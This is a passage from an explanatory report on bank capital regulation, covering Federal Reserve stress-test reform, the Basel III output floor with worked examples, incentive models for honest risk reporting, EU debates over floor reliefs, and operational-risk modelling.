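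On the same day, the Federal Reserve opened a new 60-day consultation on its model of noninterest income, which it wants to make more accurate for banks with different kinds of business. The claim that the package leaves total capital roughly unchanged rests partly on this model. If the revised version projects more fee income in a recession, part of the offset behind that claim will disappear.

### Taking the test out of the requirement

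Barr would prefer to keep the models private and stop using the results to set the buffer. A bank would then gain much less from gaming the test. The legal argument for publishing the models would also no longer apply, because the models would not determine a binding requirement. The Federal Reserve could change its models quickly and run several scenarios each year, including unusual ones such as high inflation during a recession. It would still publish each bank's results.

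Barr would replace the buffer with fixed rules. He thinks the present minimum of 2.5% would be about right for most banks outside the largest, globally important ones. The change would matter little to many of them, since more than half of the banks in the 2026 test would get the minimum anyway, before counting dividends. The largest trading banks have usually needed more than 2.5%, and Barr would cover most of the difference with a new requirement based on the risks in their trading books. In exceptional cases, the Federal Reserve could order a particular bank to hold more, much as British supervisors do.

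He admits that fixed rules would follow each bank's risks less closely. A credit card lender and a mortgage lender could end up with the same buffer even if one would lose far more in a recession. The plan would also move some of the gaming elsewhere, because banks would still want to reduce their risk-weighted assets and could study the formula that the trading requirement would need.

Sarah Flowers, the Bank Policy Institute's head of capital advocacy, called the idea "poor policy" and said it would abandon the progress towards transparency, Banking Dive reported. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, reached a conclusion close to Barr's after the September vote. He wants supervisors to use the test to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions, and to stop relying on it to set capital.

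Barr's plan depends on raising the fixed requirements enough to replace the buffer, but the Federal Reserve has been moving in the other direction. In March 2026 it proposed broader changes to the capital rules. Barr opposed them in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr* (2026) because, combined with the stress-test changes, they would reduce the common equity that large banks must hold.

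## How the output floor works

A supervisory stress test needs a second model, which the supervisor has to build, defend and keep up to date. The output floor needs only the standardized approach. A bank keeps its internal models, but the risk-weighted assets (RWA) it uses for its capital ratios can fall only so far below the standardized total:

Final RWA = max(modelled RWA, 72.5% × standardized RWA)

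The "modelled" total also covers business the bank does not model. The Basel Committee's *Calculation of minimum risk-based capital requirements* lets banks use approved models for credit and market risk but requires a standardized formula for operational risk. For the second total, the bank recalculates everything without its internal models.

### The Basel Committee's example

The Committee illustrates the rule with a bank that has three classes of loans and other credit exposures.

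| | Bank's own calculation | Standardized calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Operational risk (always standardized) | 12 | 12 |
| Market risk | 2 | 4 |
| Credit risk, class A | 45 | 80 |
| Credit risk, class B | 5 | 32 |
| Credit risk, class C (no internal model) | 12 | 12 |
| Sum | 76 | 140 |

The floor is 72.5% of 140, or 101.5. This is more than 76, so the bank must use 101.5. Arnal and Lannoo also calculate the capital the bank would need. At the minimum of 8%, it needs 8.12, compared with 6.08 without the floor and 11.20 if it had no models. If it has 10 of capital, the floor lowers its reported capital ratio from 13.2% to 9.9%, even though its loans and capital have not changed.

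The 72.5% sets the lowest RWA a bank may use, as a share of its standardized RWA, and the ordinary capital ratios then apply to that figure. People sometimes mistake the percentage for a capital ratio, but no bank has to hold capital equal to 72.5% of its assets. A bank's requirement can also rise by more than 27.5%. Under the floor, models can take at most 27.5% off the standardized total, but this bank's models had taken off much more, so its requirement rises by a third.

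A bank can still understate its risk by a fair amount before the floor has any effect. The hypothetical bank from the first section has a standardized total of 500, so its floor is 362.5. With a probability of default (PD) of 1% on its loans to unrated companies, its modelled RWA are 419, and the floor has no effect until the bank lowers the PD below about 0.65%. If it cuts the PD to 0.5%, the modelled figure drops to 328 and the floor raises it to 362.5, so the bank keeps more than half of the reduction.

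The Basel Committee's timetable gradually raises the floor from 50% in 2023 to 72.5% in 2028, though some jurisdictions have chosen later dates. At 50%, the floor for the bank in the table would be 70, too low to have any effect. During this period, the Committee also lets supervisors cap the increase in a bank's RWA at 25%, which would limit this bank's RWA to 95.

### One floor for the whole bank

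Regulation Tomorrow's *BCBS consults on capital floors* (2015) noted that when the Committee first consulted on the design in December 2014, it had not settled whether to apply the floor to the total or to parts of it. The Committee could have set a separate floor for each type of risk or each class of loans, but it chose a single floor on the total. This choice changes the result even if the percentage stays at 72.5%.

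| Where the floor applies | RWA in the Committee's example | Capital at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 76.0 | 6.08 |
| Total RWA (Basel III) | 101.5 | 8.12 |
| Each type of risk | 104.8 | 8.38 |
| Each line of the table | 108.1 | 8.65 |

Separate floors can never give a lower total than a single floor, because a high figure for one portfolio cannot offset a low one for another. Suppose a bank has two portfolios, each with standardized RWA of 100, and its models give 95 for the first and 50 for the second. The total is 145, exactly 72.5% of 200, so the single floor does not raise it, even if the second model is too optimistic. With separate floors, the second portfolio would count as 72.5 and the total would be 167.5.

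Business that a bank does not model has the same effect, since it enters both totals at the full standardized amount. If such business makes up half of a bank's standardized RWA, the modelled half can fall to 45% of its standardized figure before the floor takes effect. A bank that models almost everything reaches the floor after a much smaller reduction. The floor could therefore affect two banks with the same models and the same corporate loans differently if one also has a large business on the standardized approach.

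A single floor is better for banks with some very safe loans. The standardized approach overstates the risk of those loans, and a separate floor for each portfolio would carry over that overstatement even at a bank whose total looked reasonable. The single floor also fits the Committee's stated aim of making banks' overall capital ratios easier to compare. But it gives a supervisor little help in finding a bad model. In the two-portfolio example, the supervisor would have to look at the second model separately to notice that it gives half the standardized figure.

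### What changes when the floor binds

A floor binds when it sets the bank's RWA in place of the bank's own calculation. While it binds, the capital required for a new loan depends on the loan's standardized weight. Suppose a bank can lend 100 to either of two unrated companies. Both carry a standardized weight of 100%, but the bank's model gives one a weight of 30% and the other 90%. After funding costs and expected losses, the safer loan earns 0.5 a year and the riskier one earns 1.2.

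| | Safer loan | Riskier loan |
|---|---|---|
| Internal risk weight | 30% | 90% |
| Capital if the model sets RWA | 2.40 | 7.20 |
| Annual return on that capital | 21% | 17% |
| Capital if the floor binds | 5.80 | 5.80 |
| Annual return on that capital | 9% | 21% |

Without the floor, the bank would prefer the safer loan, but with it both loans require the same capital and the riskier one pays more than twice as much. Basel I had the same fault, which models were supposed to fix. Finans Danmark, the Danish banks' lobby group, complains in *Impact of final Basel III in Denmark* that a loan to a large unrated company with decades of clean history would require more capital than a loan to a new online shop.

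The Committee's example also shows that this incentive has a limit. The bank has modelled RWA of 76 and a floor of 101.5. Every 100 of loans it moves from the safer company to the riskier one adds 60 to its modelled RWA and nothing to the floor. Once it has moved 42.5, its modelled RWA reaches 101.5, and any further risk requires more capital. At that point the bank holds a third more capital than it would have without the floor, but by its own measure it also has a third more risk. If banks added risk up to this limit, the floor would make them little safer.

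The leverage ratio ignores risk weights and creates the same incentive, so banks' response to it is some evidence of how strongly they would respond to an output floor. Acosta-Smith, Grill and Lang (2018) estimate that banks bound by the leverage ratio raise their ratio of RWA to total assets by 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points. They calculate that under a 3% leverage ratio, a bank would still be significantly less likely to get into distress after a 6-point increase. Banks therefore do seem to respond, but not enough to cancel the benefit. The response to an output floor may be somewhat different, since standardized weights at least distinguish government bonds from company loans.

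*Leverage ratio requirement, credit allocation and bank stability* (Kiema and Jokivuolle, 2011) found another drawback. In the paper's model, banks initially specialize in either low-risk or high-risk loans. A 3% leverage ratio makes pure low-risk lending unprofitable, so banks that hold a mixture replace the low-risk specialists. Interest rates and the total amount of each kind of lending hardly change, but more banks now hold the low-risk loans. Spreading those loans across more banks helps if they turn out a little worse than the banks' risk models predicted, but more banks fail if they turn out much worse, as American subprime mortgages did. A much higher leverage ratio avoids this problem because banks have enough capital to absorb the losses.

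When the floor binds, cutting a PD no longer saves capital straight away, which removes the usual reason to understate it. But a low PD still benefits a bank that plans to take on more risk, because it leaves more room before the bank's modelled total reaches the floor. Accurate estimates also lose some of their value, and Informa Connect's *How is the Standardised Approach floor changing the game for banks?* suggests that banks may ask whether some of their expensive models are still worth keeping. It adds that a bank can no longer easily tell how much capital a single loan uses, because this depends on whether the rest of the bank is above or below the floor when it makes the loan. A few large deals elsewhere in the bank can change that.

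Whether the floor binds also depends on the economy. *Macroeconomic dynamics of the output floor*, a Bank of England paper, points out that standardized weights do not vary with economic conditions. Banks' PD estimates, however, often fall in good years and rise in bad ones. The floor is therefore most likely to bind in a boom, when low PDs reduce the modelled total, and may stop binding in a recession.

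### Other limits on banks' models

The Committee designed the output floor to replace an older one. When Basel II first allowed banks to model their loans, regulators kept requirements from falling below a set share of the Basel I level, eventually 80%. They meant this to prevent sudden changes, but countries kept it in different forms long after the transition. By 2015 it did not constrain most large banks, according to the consultancy Risk Control (2015), because it left out important newer parts of the capital requirement. A floor becomes weaker if regulators add to the main calculation without updating the benchmark to match.

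Basel III also sets minimums, called input floors, for the estimates that go into the formula. A bank must now assume a PD of at least 0.05% for a company, however safe it seems. OpenAfterHours' *Basel 3.1 Framework Differences*, a guide to the UK version of the rules, lists the previous minimum as 0.03%. Where banks estimate loss given default (LGD) themselves, the minimum depends on the collateral and is 25% for an unsecured loan to a company.

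These minimums apply to each loan, so a bank cannot use cautious estimates on some loans to make up for low estimates on others, but they are low. With a PD of 0.05%, an LGD of 25% and a maturity of two and a half years, the formula gives a risk weight of about 11%, compared with 100% for an unrated company under the standardized approach. The minimums would also have done little to correct the worst errors in the German data, which were on loans with an average PD of 0.06%, just above the new minimum.

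The United States went further than Basel III. Under the Collins amendment, part of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a large bank that uses internal models must calculate its capital ratios with both the models and the standardized approach, and meet its requirements with the lower ratio. This works like a floor of 100%, so a model can raise the requirement but not reduce it below the standardized amount. Unlike the Basel benchmark, the US standardized total leaves out operational risk, so the bank in the Committee's example would use 128, not 140. The March 2026 proposal would end internal models for credit risk and have the largest US banks make a single calculation.

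The leverage ratio is the crudest limit and the hardest to game with a risk model. Under Basel rules, a bank needs Tier 1 capital of at least 3% of its total exposures. It also needs Tier 1 capital of 8.5% of its risk-weighted assets (RWA), including the standard buffer. The leverage ratio requires more capital than the RWA rule only when RWA are less than about 35% of exposures. This can happen because the bank's assets are safe or because its models understate their risk.

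Before the financial crisis, some banks looked safe when judged by risk weights alone but were in trouble soon afterwards. Swissinfo reported that Philipp Hildebrand, then vice-chairman of the Swiss National Bank, said UBS and Credit Suisse had been among the best-capitalized large international banks on risk-based measures. UBS needed a government rescue in October 2008. Switzerland then introduced a leverage limit for both banks.

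A bank must satisfy all of these limits at once, so their separate effects can't be added up. With its PD at 0.5%, the hypothetical bank needs Tier 1 capital of 27.9 against its modelled RWA. The leverage ratio already requires 30, because the bank has 1,000 of assets. The output floor raises the risk-based requirement by 2.9, to 30.8, but the bank's actual requirement rises by only 0.8, from 30 to 30.8.

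Something similar happens in real data. The Basel Committee's *Basel III Monitoring Report* (2026) estimates the effect of the final rules on two groups of banks. For the group of mostly smaller banks, the output floor adds 3.6% to required Tier 1 capital, but 2.6 percentage points of the increase in risk-based requirements replace capital that the leverage ratio already required. The total requirement rises by only 0.8%.

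### Where 72.5% came from

The Basel Committee's *Capital floors* (2014) argued that a floor would limit the damage from bad models and measurement errors, make banks easier to compare, and stop capital across the banking system from falling below a certain level. The paper left the percentage for later, partly because the floor would be a percentage of the capital required under the standardized approaches, which the Committee was still rewriting.

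According to the banking scholar Resti, the Committee was considering a figure between 60% and 90% in 2016. For the bank in the Committee's example, that would put the floor between 84 and 126 of RWA. The Committee planned to use an impact study, in which banks calculate their requirements under the proposed rules, to help choose the figure. The central bank governors and supervisors who oversee the Committee had also told it not to raise overall capital requirements significantly. An impact study could show whether a proposed floor would do that, but not how much capital a bank with accurate models would need.

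Regulators from different countries, with different interests, agreed on the final number in December 2017 after what Risk Control (2020) calls "at times bitter negotiations". Banks with many low-risk mortgages or loans to unrated companies get the largest reductions from their models, so they lose the most from a high floor. Such banks are common in parts of Europe, while US banks already faced their stricter rule at home.

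The 72.5% floor is a political compromise, and 70% or 75% would have been about as easy to defend. No percentage of standardized RWA could separate good models from bad ones. Suppose two banks each have standardized RWA of 100. The first has very safe loans, and its accurate model gives 50. The second has risky loans that an accurate model would put at 120, but its own model gives 80. The floor raises the first bank's figure to 72.5 and leaves the second bank's at 80.

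### Why a crude minimum can encourage honesty

Even so, a minimum that ignores a bank's own risk estimates may lead the bank to report them more honestly. Blum (2008), in *Why 'Basel II' may need a leverage ratio restriction*, made this argument about the leverage ratio. He considers a supervisor with only a limited ability to identify or punish dishonest banks. If banks that report more risk must then hold more capital, risky banks have a reason to pose as safe ones. A minimum that applies whatever they report reduces what they gain by doing so.

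In a simplified example with made-up numbers, a risky bank should hold 12 units of capital and a safe bank 4. Each unit costs the owners 0.1 a year more than deposits would, so a risky bank that claims to be safe saves 0.8 a year. The supervisor has a 10% chance of catching it and can take at most the bank's capital of 4. The expected penalty is therefore 0.4, so lying is profitable. If every bank must hold at least 7, lying saves only 0.5 and the expected penalty rises to 0.7, so the risky bank does better by telling the truth.

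With a minimum of k, lying saves 0.1 × (12 − k) and costs q × k, where q is the chance of getting caught. Honesty therefore pays when:

k ≥ 1.2 / (0.1 + q)

| Chance of catching a lie | Minimum capital that makes honesty pay |
|---|---|
| 5% | 8 |
| 10% | 6 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 50% | 2 |

If the supervisor catches at least one in five lying banks, the safe bank's ordinary requirement of 4 is enough, and no extra minimum is needed. *Optimal Bank Capital Requirements* (Berardi and Marcelletti, 2017), summarizing Blum's result, notes that below that rate, weaker supervision requires a higher minimum. This burdens safe banks, which must hold 6 or 8 when their loans justify only 4.

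Blum identifies a second benefit, which the example leaves out. Holding more capital makes pretending to be safe less attractive to a risky bank, because its owners bear more of the loss if it fails. Owners of a failed bank lose only their capital, and deposit insurance covers the rest. If the risky bank loses 10 in a bad year and has 4 of capital, its owners lose 4 and the insurer loses 6. With 7 of capital, the owners lose 7 and the insurer loses 3.

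The argument assumes that capital costs the bank more than deposits do and that the bank knows its own risk. In practice, a low PD may be an honest mistake that no incentive would correct. The argument also assumes that the supervisor catches some liars, because in the example a bank that never gets caught will lie whenever the minimum is below 12. Kiema and Jokivuolle (2010), in *Leverage Ratio Requirement and Credit Allocation under Basel III*, point out that Blum considers loans of only one risk type, so his analysis leaves out the shift from safer to riskier loans that a binding minimum encourages.

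Later work supports the general idea under somewhat different assumptions. Wu and Zhao, in *Optimal Leverage Ratio and Capital Requirements with Limited Regulatory Power*, conclude that a risk-weighted requirement alone is never best if it ignores banks' incentive to misreport. Kowalik (2011), in *Bank Capital Regulation and Secondary Markets for Bank Assets*, models a supervisor who inspects banks but sometimes mistakes a good loan for a bad one, or the reverse. The more often this happens, the more capital good banks must hold, and if inspections are unreliable or expensive enough, the best rule is the same requirement for every bank. Kowalik adds that banks have more to gain from misreporting when they can sell their loans, since a flattering report also raises the sale price.

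The main challenge to Blum's result is Colliard's (2015) argument, in *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation*, that it depends on there being only two types of bank and two levels of loss. With more types, a minimum affects only the bottom of the scale. Suppose there are three grades of risk, capital again costs 0.1 per unit, and understating risk costs a bank 0.3 per grade in effort and possible penalties.

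| True risk | Original requirement | With a minimum of 6 | With a flatter scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Medium | 8 | 8 | 8.5 |
| High | 12 | 12 | 11 |

Under the original requirements, a bank saves 0.4 by claiming to be one grade safer, so medium- and high-risk banks both understate their risk. The minimum stops the medium-risk bank, which would now save only 0.2, but the high-risk bank can still save 0.4 by reporting medium risk. The flatter scale reduces the saving to 0.25 at each step, and neither bank lies. Colliard also concludes that a regulator without penalties should make capital requirements respond less to what banks report across the whole range.

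Colliard also argues that a minimum can make misreporting worse. When it binds on safe banks, they lend less, and interest rates on loans rise. Riskier banks, which the minimum does not constrain, then earn more from each extra loan and have a stronger reason to report low risk so that they can lend more. He applies this warning to the leverage ratio, the Collins amendment and floors based on the standardized approach. The size of the effect depends on how much lending the safe banks give up, and Kiema and Jokivuolle's simulations suggest that it would be very small at a leverage ratio of 3%.

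Colliard prefers penalties for banks whose losses are much larger than their models predicted, as in the multiplier for trading models. These penalties don't work when models disagree only about very rare losses. A bank that reported almost no chance of such a loss will hold little capital against it, so if the loss occurs, the bank will fail and have nothing left to pay the penalty. If the government is unwilling to rescue banks that reported their risks cautiously, Colliard finds two remaining options. The regulator can require enough capital that even a bank with a very optimistic model would survive to pay the penalty, or it can reward banks for reporting high risk.

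## Who the output floor binds and the dispute over changing it

Few large jurisdictions have raised the output floor to its full 72.5%. The EU began at 50% in January 2025 and moved to 55% in January 2026. Its floor will rise by five points a year to 70% in 2029, then to 72.5% on 1 January 2030. For the hypothetical bank with a standardized total of 500 and modelled RWA of 328, the floor would not bind until 2029, when it rises from 325 to 350. European banks and supervisors are therefore arguing about a rule that has not yet had its main effects.

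### Where the floor applies

At the end of September 2025, the floor was in effect in around 80% of the Basel Committee's 27 member jurisdictions. That count includes EU countries, where the floor was only 50%. The staff paper accompanying the European Commission's *Competitiveness of the Banking Sector and the Single Market in Banking* (2026) lists the position of the main jurisdictions in July.

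| Jurisdiction | Floor in July 2026 | Next steps |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 72.5% | None, already at the full level |
| Canada | 67.5% | Frozen |
| Japan | 60% | 72.5% by 31 March 2029 |
| EU | 55% | 60% in January 2027, 72.5% from January 2030 |
| UK | Not started | Starts on 1 January 2027, full level by January 2030 |
| US | None | Proposal to end internal models for credit risk |

The UK delayed its start by a year, partly to see what the United States would do, according to JD Supra. Canada's freeze has had a modest effect so far. For the bank in the Basel Committee's example, which has a standardized total of 140, the floor would be 94.5 under the freeze instead of 101.5.

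The EU has also softened its floor with temporary reliefs that outlast the phase-in. Until the end of 2032, a bank calculating the floor may give some unrated companies a risk weight of 65% instead of 100% if it estimates their probability of default (PD) at 0.5% or less. Member states may allow lower weights for some home loans, and narrower reliefs cover derivatives and securitizations. Arnal and Lannoo point out that the law allows extensions of up to four years, so some reliefs could last until the end of 2036.

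### How much capital the floor adds

In March 2026 the Basel Committee estimated the effect of its final rules using June 2025 data. It assumed that the rules applied in full and that banks did not change their behavior.

| | Large international banks | Other, mostly smaller banks |
|---|---|---|
| Banks in the sample | 101 | 49 |
| CET1 ratio under current rules | 13.9% | 19.1% |
| CET1 ratio under the full rules | 13.4% | 17.6% |
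| Change in required Tier 1 capital | +1.7% | +0.8% |
| Largest source of higher risk-based requirements | Market risk, +1.7 points | Output floor, +3.6 points |

The floor adds the most for the smaller banks, although much of what it adds replaces capital that the leverage ratio already required. In the Basel Committee's previous report, six months earlier, it added 3.0 points for those banks. Between the two reports, the estimated effect of all the rules on large European banks fell from 2.5% to 1.0% because EU banks had started to report under most of the new rules, so more of the increase was already in the starting figure.

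The 150 banks together were only €1.0 billion short of the capital they would need. Hardly any would have to raise money to meet the requirements, but the floor could still affect their decisions. Banks like to keep a margin above the minimum, and a bank whose ratio falls may rebuild that margin by lending less or paying smaller dividends.

Estimates of how many banks the floor will bind differ widely. Commission staff cite EBA research showing that either the floor or the leverage ratio will constrain nearly 80% of EU banks. That figure is a poor guide to the floor because it includes banks that only the leverage ratio constrains. The staff also cite newer ECB research, which suggests that the floor will bind about 20 of the 111 banks the ECB supervises directly, or fewer than one in five. *Basel III output floor set to bind 24% of banks* reported a projection from end-2021 data that the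 share of banks bound worldwide would rise from 6% to almost a quarter by 2028.

Walker (2025), in *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor*, estimates that the full floor would add about €500 billion to EU banks' risk-weighted assets (RWA) by 2033, an average increase of 8%. At a Tier 1 requirement of 8.5%, those banks would need about €42 billion more capital, less any of that amount the leverage ratio already requires them to hold.

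### Why home loans and unrated companies matter

The floor raises requirements most at banks that model mostly very safe loans. Suppose a specialist mortgage lender has 1,000 of home loans, with an average risk weight of 30% under the standardized approach and 10% under its own model. Its modelled RWA are 100, but the floor, at 72.5% of standardized RWA, is 217.5, so its RWA more than double. A larger bank with the same loans plus 900 of RWA that it does not model has total RWA of 1,000 and a floor of 870, so the floor does not affect it.

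Loans to unrated companies have a similar gap. The standardized weight is usually 100%, while the model formula gives 17% for a company with a PD of 0.05%. Most European companies have no rating because they borrow from banks rather than bond investors. American banks also sell many of their mortgages to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, while European banks tend to keep theirs. A floor at the same percentage would therefore bind more often in Europe even if European and American banks had equally good models.

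### The options for changing the EU floor

In the Bankenverband's *Competitiveness in the banking sector* (January 2026), German banks asked for the reliefs to continue as a "quick fix". From February to April, the European Commission's *Targeted consultation on the competitiveness of the EU banking sector* asked whether to extend the reliefs or make them permanent, whether to apply the floor only to whole banking groups, and whether to change its 72.5% level.

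The European Banking Federation supported the first two changes and a more risk-sensitive floor, but gave less weight to lowering the percentage. In *Restoring Banking Competitiveness to Increase the EU’s Financing Capacity* (2026), the French Banking Federation asked for permanent reliefs covering home loans, unrated companies and the hedging banks do for clients. Some lobby groups also want to write the reliefs into the standardized approach, which would lower requirements at banks without internal models.

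According to *Rewriting the output floor* (Walker, 2026), permanent reliefs would give banks the largest reduction by 2033, while changes to the treatment of market risk would help some banks and hurt others. In the Basel Committee's example, leaving market risk out of the floor would lower the bank's RWA from 101.5 to 100.6. But if the bank's trading models gave a market risk RWA of 4, the same as the standardized approach, instead of 2, the change would raise its total RWA from 101.5 to 102.6, because its trading business would no longer help to offset the low figures for its loans.

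Applying the floor only at group level would remove an EU addition to the Basel standard. The Commission proposed a group-level floor in 2021, but the final law also applies it to each subsidiary. Countries can grant an exemption within domestic groups. Countries that host foreign-owned banks wanted capital to stay in the local subsidiary, where a parent in trouble could not withdraw it. Arnal and Lannoo would reconsider the subsidiary-level floor only as part of closer banking integration, with enforceable guarantees from the parent to protect the subsidiary.

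In its July plan, the European Commission promised "clear proposals" on the floor and on the reliefs for mortgages and unrated companies, but did not choose among the options. It acknowledged that removing the need for ratings could discourage companies from getting them, which would leave investors with less information. It also warned that more mortgage lending could push up house prices where homes are scarce.

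Berrigan (2026), the Commission's senior official for financial services, expects the Commission to deliver its legislative proposals in the first quarter of 2027. The European Parliament and the member states must then agree on them. Wilkes (2026, *EU’s plan to get competitive faces big legislative hurdles*) doubted that such a large and controversial package would produce quick results. The EBA aims to advise on changes before the end of 2026 (Wilkes, 2026, *EBA brainstorming ways to make capital rules competitive*). In April it recommended keeping banks' capital at its current level and simplifying other requirements (Agence Europe, *European Banking Authority sets out its priorities for strengthening competitiveness*).

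### Whether the floor needs changing

Supervisors disagree about changing the output floor. The French supervisor, the ACPR, wants permanent changes, while its Dutch and Finnish counterparts have resisted capital relief (Wilkes, October 2026, *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU’s output floor*). On 1 December a senior ACPR official argued that model reviews and repairs had already dealt with the unjustified variation in risk-weighted assets (Alexander, 2026, *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms*).

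The reviews corrected a good deal but, as Arnal and Lannoo reply, material variation remained. A one-time correction also leaves in place the incentive to underestimate risk, so a model that passed inspection in 2019 could still produce low figures for borrowers the bank took on later.

Critics of the floor also say the Basel Committee used only US data to set the standardized weights. Commission staff report this claim without testing it. Regulators could check whether the weights are wrong for Europe by comparing them with European losses for each type of loan. If they are wrong, the Basel Committee could correct them for everyone, whereas a permanent EU relief would take effect without that check.

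Banks also point to the United States. *Europe's next chore* (Wilkes, 2026) describes the US decision as a rejection of the floor that leaves the EU with difficult choices. Arnal and Lannoo think the US decision is a poor precedent, because a country that removes internal models for credit risk has much less need for a limit on them. They take the competitive threat more seriously in trading, where both systems still allow models, and favor narrow, temporary relief there. They also cite an ECB estimate that the largest EU banks would have faced stricter requirements under the pre-reform US rules than they do at home, but they are cautious about it because the ECB published few details of its method.

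Arnal and Lannoo would leave the floor alone, mainly because it makes capital ratios comparable between banks. They add that the EU pushed hard for a credible floor in the Basel negotiations and would struggle to hold other countries to the agreement if it weakened the floor at home. Banks have already built systems for the current rules, so reopening the rules would create costs and uncertainty. Where supervisors require extra capital for model risk that the floor already covers, Arnal and Lannoo would reduce the supervisors' requirement to remove the overlap.

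This is a strong case for keeping a floor, but a weaker case for keeping every detail of the present one. Small average effects don't help a specialist mortgage bank whose RWA double. Changing the rules would also cost just as much if the change made the standardized weights more accurate.

### Effects on lending and risk-taking

The European floor has applied for less than two years, and at low percentages, so we have little direct evidence about its effect on lending. Commission staff quote an ECB survey in which 1% of companies had a loan application rejected in 2025, down from 3% in 2024. The share that faced any obstacle to getting a bank loan fell from 15% to 7%. Fewer companies now apply (24%, compared with 34% in 2014), and those that don't most often say they have enough money of their own.

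These answers fit the view of Arnal and Lannoo, and of the euro area's central banks, that there is no evidence of capital requirements holding back lending. But the survey has no comparison group, so it cannot separate the effect of capital rules from that of interest rates or weak demand. It also cannot show what a floor of 72.5% will do, because the floor was 50% in 2025. Elsewhere in the same paper, Commission staff write that banks' share of corporate debt has dropped by 11 percentage points since the financial crisis because stricter rules forced banks to shrink, but they do not test that explanation.

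A rough calculation suggests that German banks' warning about more expensive loans is plausible, but that the increase would be small for ordinary borrowers and largest for the safest ones, which can most easily borrow elsewhere. The calculation assumes that the floor binds, that capital costs a bank ten percentage points a year more than deposits, and that the bank passes the full cost on to the borrower. For a loan of 100 to an unrated company with a PD of 0.5%, required capital rises from 4.95 to 5.80, which adds about 0.09 percentage points to the interest rate. With a PD of 0.05%, it rises from 1.40 to 5.80, which adds 0.44 percentage points.

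There also seems to be no direct evidence on whether the floor pushes banks towards riskier loans. The closest evidence still comes from Acosta-Smith and colleagues, who found a modest shift towards riskier assets under the leverage ratio. The EU's phase-in should allow a better test, because the floor rises each January and may start to bind some banks but not others. Researchers could use the euro area's credit register to compare how the two groups lend to the same companies, much as Behn and colleagues did in Germany. One difficulty is that banks know the timetable and may change their lending before the floor binds them.

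### Weakening the floor without changing the 72.5%

Lowering the floor percentage would openly depart from the Basel agreement. Reducing the standardized total has the same effect but is harder to notice. The relief for unrated companies reduces that total and makes it depend partly on the bank's own PD estimates, which the total is supposed to check. The hypothetical bank with 450 of loans to unrated companies illustrates the effect, assuming they all qualify and the floor is 72.5%.

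| Bank's PD | Modelled RWA | Final RWA without the relief | Final RWA with the relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 419 | 419 | 419 |
| 0.5% | 328 | 362.5 | 328 |
| 0.25% | 248 | 362.5 | 248 |

At a PD of 0.5%, the relief lowers the standardized total from 500 to 342.5 and the floor from 362.5 to 248. The bank can then halve its PD again before the floor binds. Cutting the PD from 0.51% to the 0.5% threshold reduces the bank's RWA by about 34, so the relief rewards a low estimate at a point where the floor would otherwise have removed the reward.

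Defenders of the relief can fairly answer that a weight of 100% is too high for a company whose PD really is below 0.5%, but the bank decides which companies meet that threshold. Regulators could instead base a lower weight on the debts and profits in companies' audited accounts, which would identify safe companies without relying on the bank's estimate.

National choices can lower the standardized total too. In a presentation to banks, the French supervisor ACPR (2025) described an option in EU law for loans on rental property. Where it applies, a bank may split each loan into parts with different weights. This reduces the standardized requirement and so the output floor, and it can also make the loans eligible for the temporary relief for home loans.

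Temporary reliefs become harder to end as banks plan around them. The German banks already describe the end of the reliefs as a demand for more capital, although letting them expire would only complete the rule the EU adopted. Delays abroad are another reason to wait. The UK postponed its rules while it watched the United States, and the EU twice postponed its new market-risk requirements because of delays in both countries.

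Arnal and Lannoo expect many small proposals that each look reasonable but together erode the floor. They suggest that policymakers ask five questions about each one, in order:

1. Does it undermine the floor's purpose? If so, reject it.
2. Does the floor duplicate a supervisor's own capital add-on? If so, fix the add-on.
3. Is there a proven international distortion in a particular market? If so, give narrow, temporary relief.
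4. Do barriers between EU countries cause the problem? If so, remove the barriers.
5. Is the cost mainly paperwork? If so, simplify the reporting.

The result of the test depends mostly on the first question, and people who disagree about the floor will answer it differently. The French supervisor could argue that permanent reliefs only correct weights that were too high. The test would be harder to pass if anyone proposing a change also had to show how far it would lower the floor in combination with every relief already granted, because a change that looks harmless alone may stop the floor from binding when added to the others.

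## Risks that banks may no longer model for themselves

An output floor limits what a bank can gain from its own models but lets it keep them. For a few risks, the Basel Committee went further in 2017 and stopped letting banks use their own models. The main case is operational risk, which includes fraud, lawsuits and computer failures. Most of these losses are small and frequent, like card fraud, but the ones that can threaten a bank are very large and very rare.

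### How banks modelled operational risk

Basel II let banks use the "advanced measurement approach" if their supervisor agreed. For loans, the Committee wrote the formula and banks supplied the estimates, but for operational risk each bank designed the whole model. The Committee mainly set the target, which was enough capital to cover a year's operational losses in 999 years out of 1,000. Most banks went about it in roughly this way:

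1. The bank collected its own losses, normally for at least five years, and sorted them by type of event and line of business. Few banks had suffered a huge loss, so it added other banks' losses and its managers' estimates of what, say, a rogue trader might cost.
2. For each group of losses, it estimated the frequency. The usual choice was a Poisson distribution, which needs only the average number of losses a year.
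3. It fitted a second distribution to the severity, the size of each loss.
4. A computer simulated a very large number of years. For each one it drew a number of losses N from the first distribution and N sizes from the second, then added them up: L = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N.
5. The bank took the total that only one simulated year in 1,000 exceeded. It then combined the groups, using an assumption about how often their bad years coincide.

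The third step causes most of the trouble. Suppose a bank has ten years of records with ten losses a year, or 100 losses in all. Its analysts try two severity curves. One is lognormal, with a median of €0.39 million and a standard deviation of 1.75 for the logarithm of the loss. The other is a Pareto-type curve, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x million euros is (1 + x/0.5)^−1.2.

| Share of losses that are larger | Lognormal (€ million) | Pareto-type (€ million) |
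|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 in 10 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| 1 in 100 | 23 | 23 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 86 | 158 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 258 | 1,077 |

The bank should have seen about one loss above €23 million. Up to that size, the curves are so close that 100 losses are too few to distinguish them, and the lognormal gives a slightly higher figure at the 1-in-10 level. But capital depends on the bottom row, because ten losses a year make 10,000 losses in 1,000 years, and when losses are this uneven, the worst year in 1,000 is usually the one with the largest single loss. Adding an average year's losses gives a requirement of about €275 million with the lognormal curve (including €18 million for the average year) and €1,100 million with the other (including €25 million). An analyst can therefore cut the bank's requirement by three quarters, within the rules, by choosing the lognormal.

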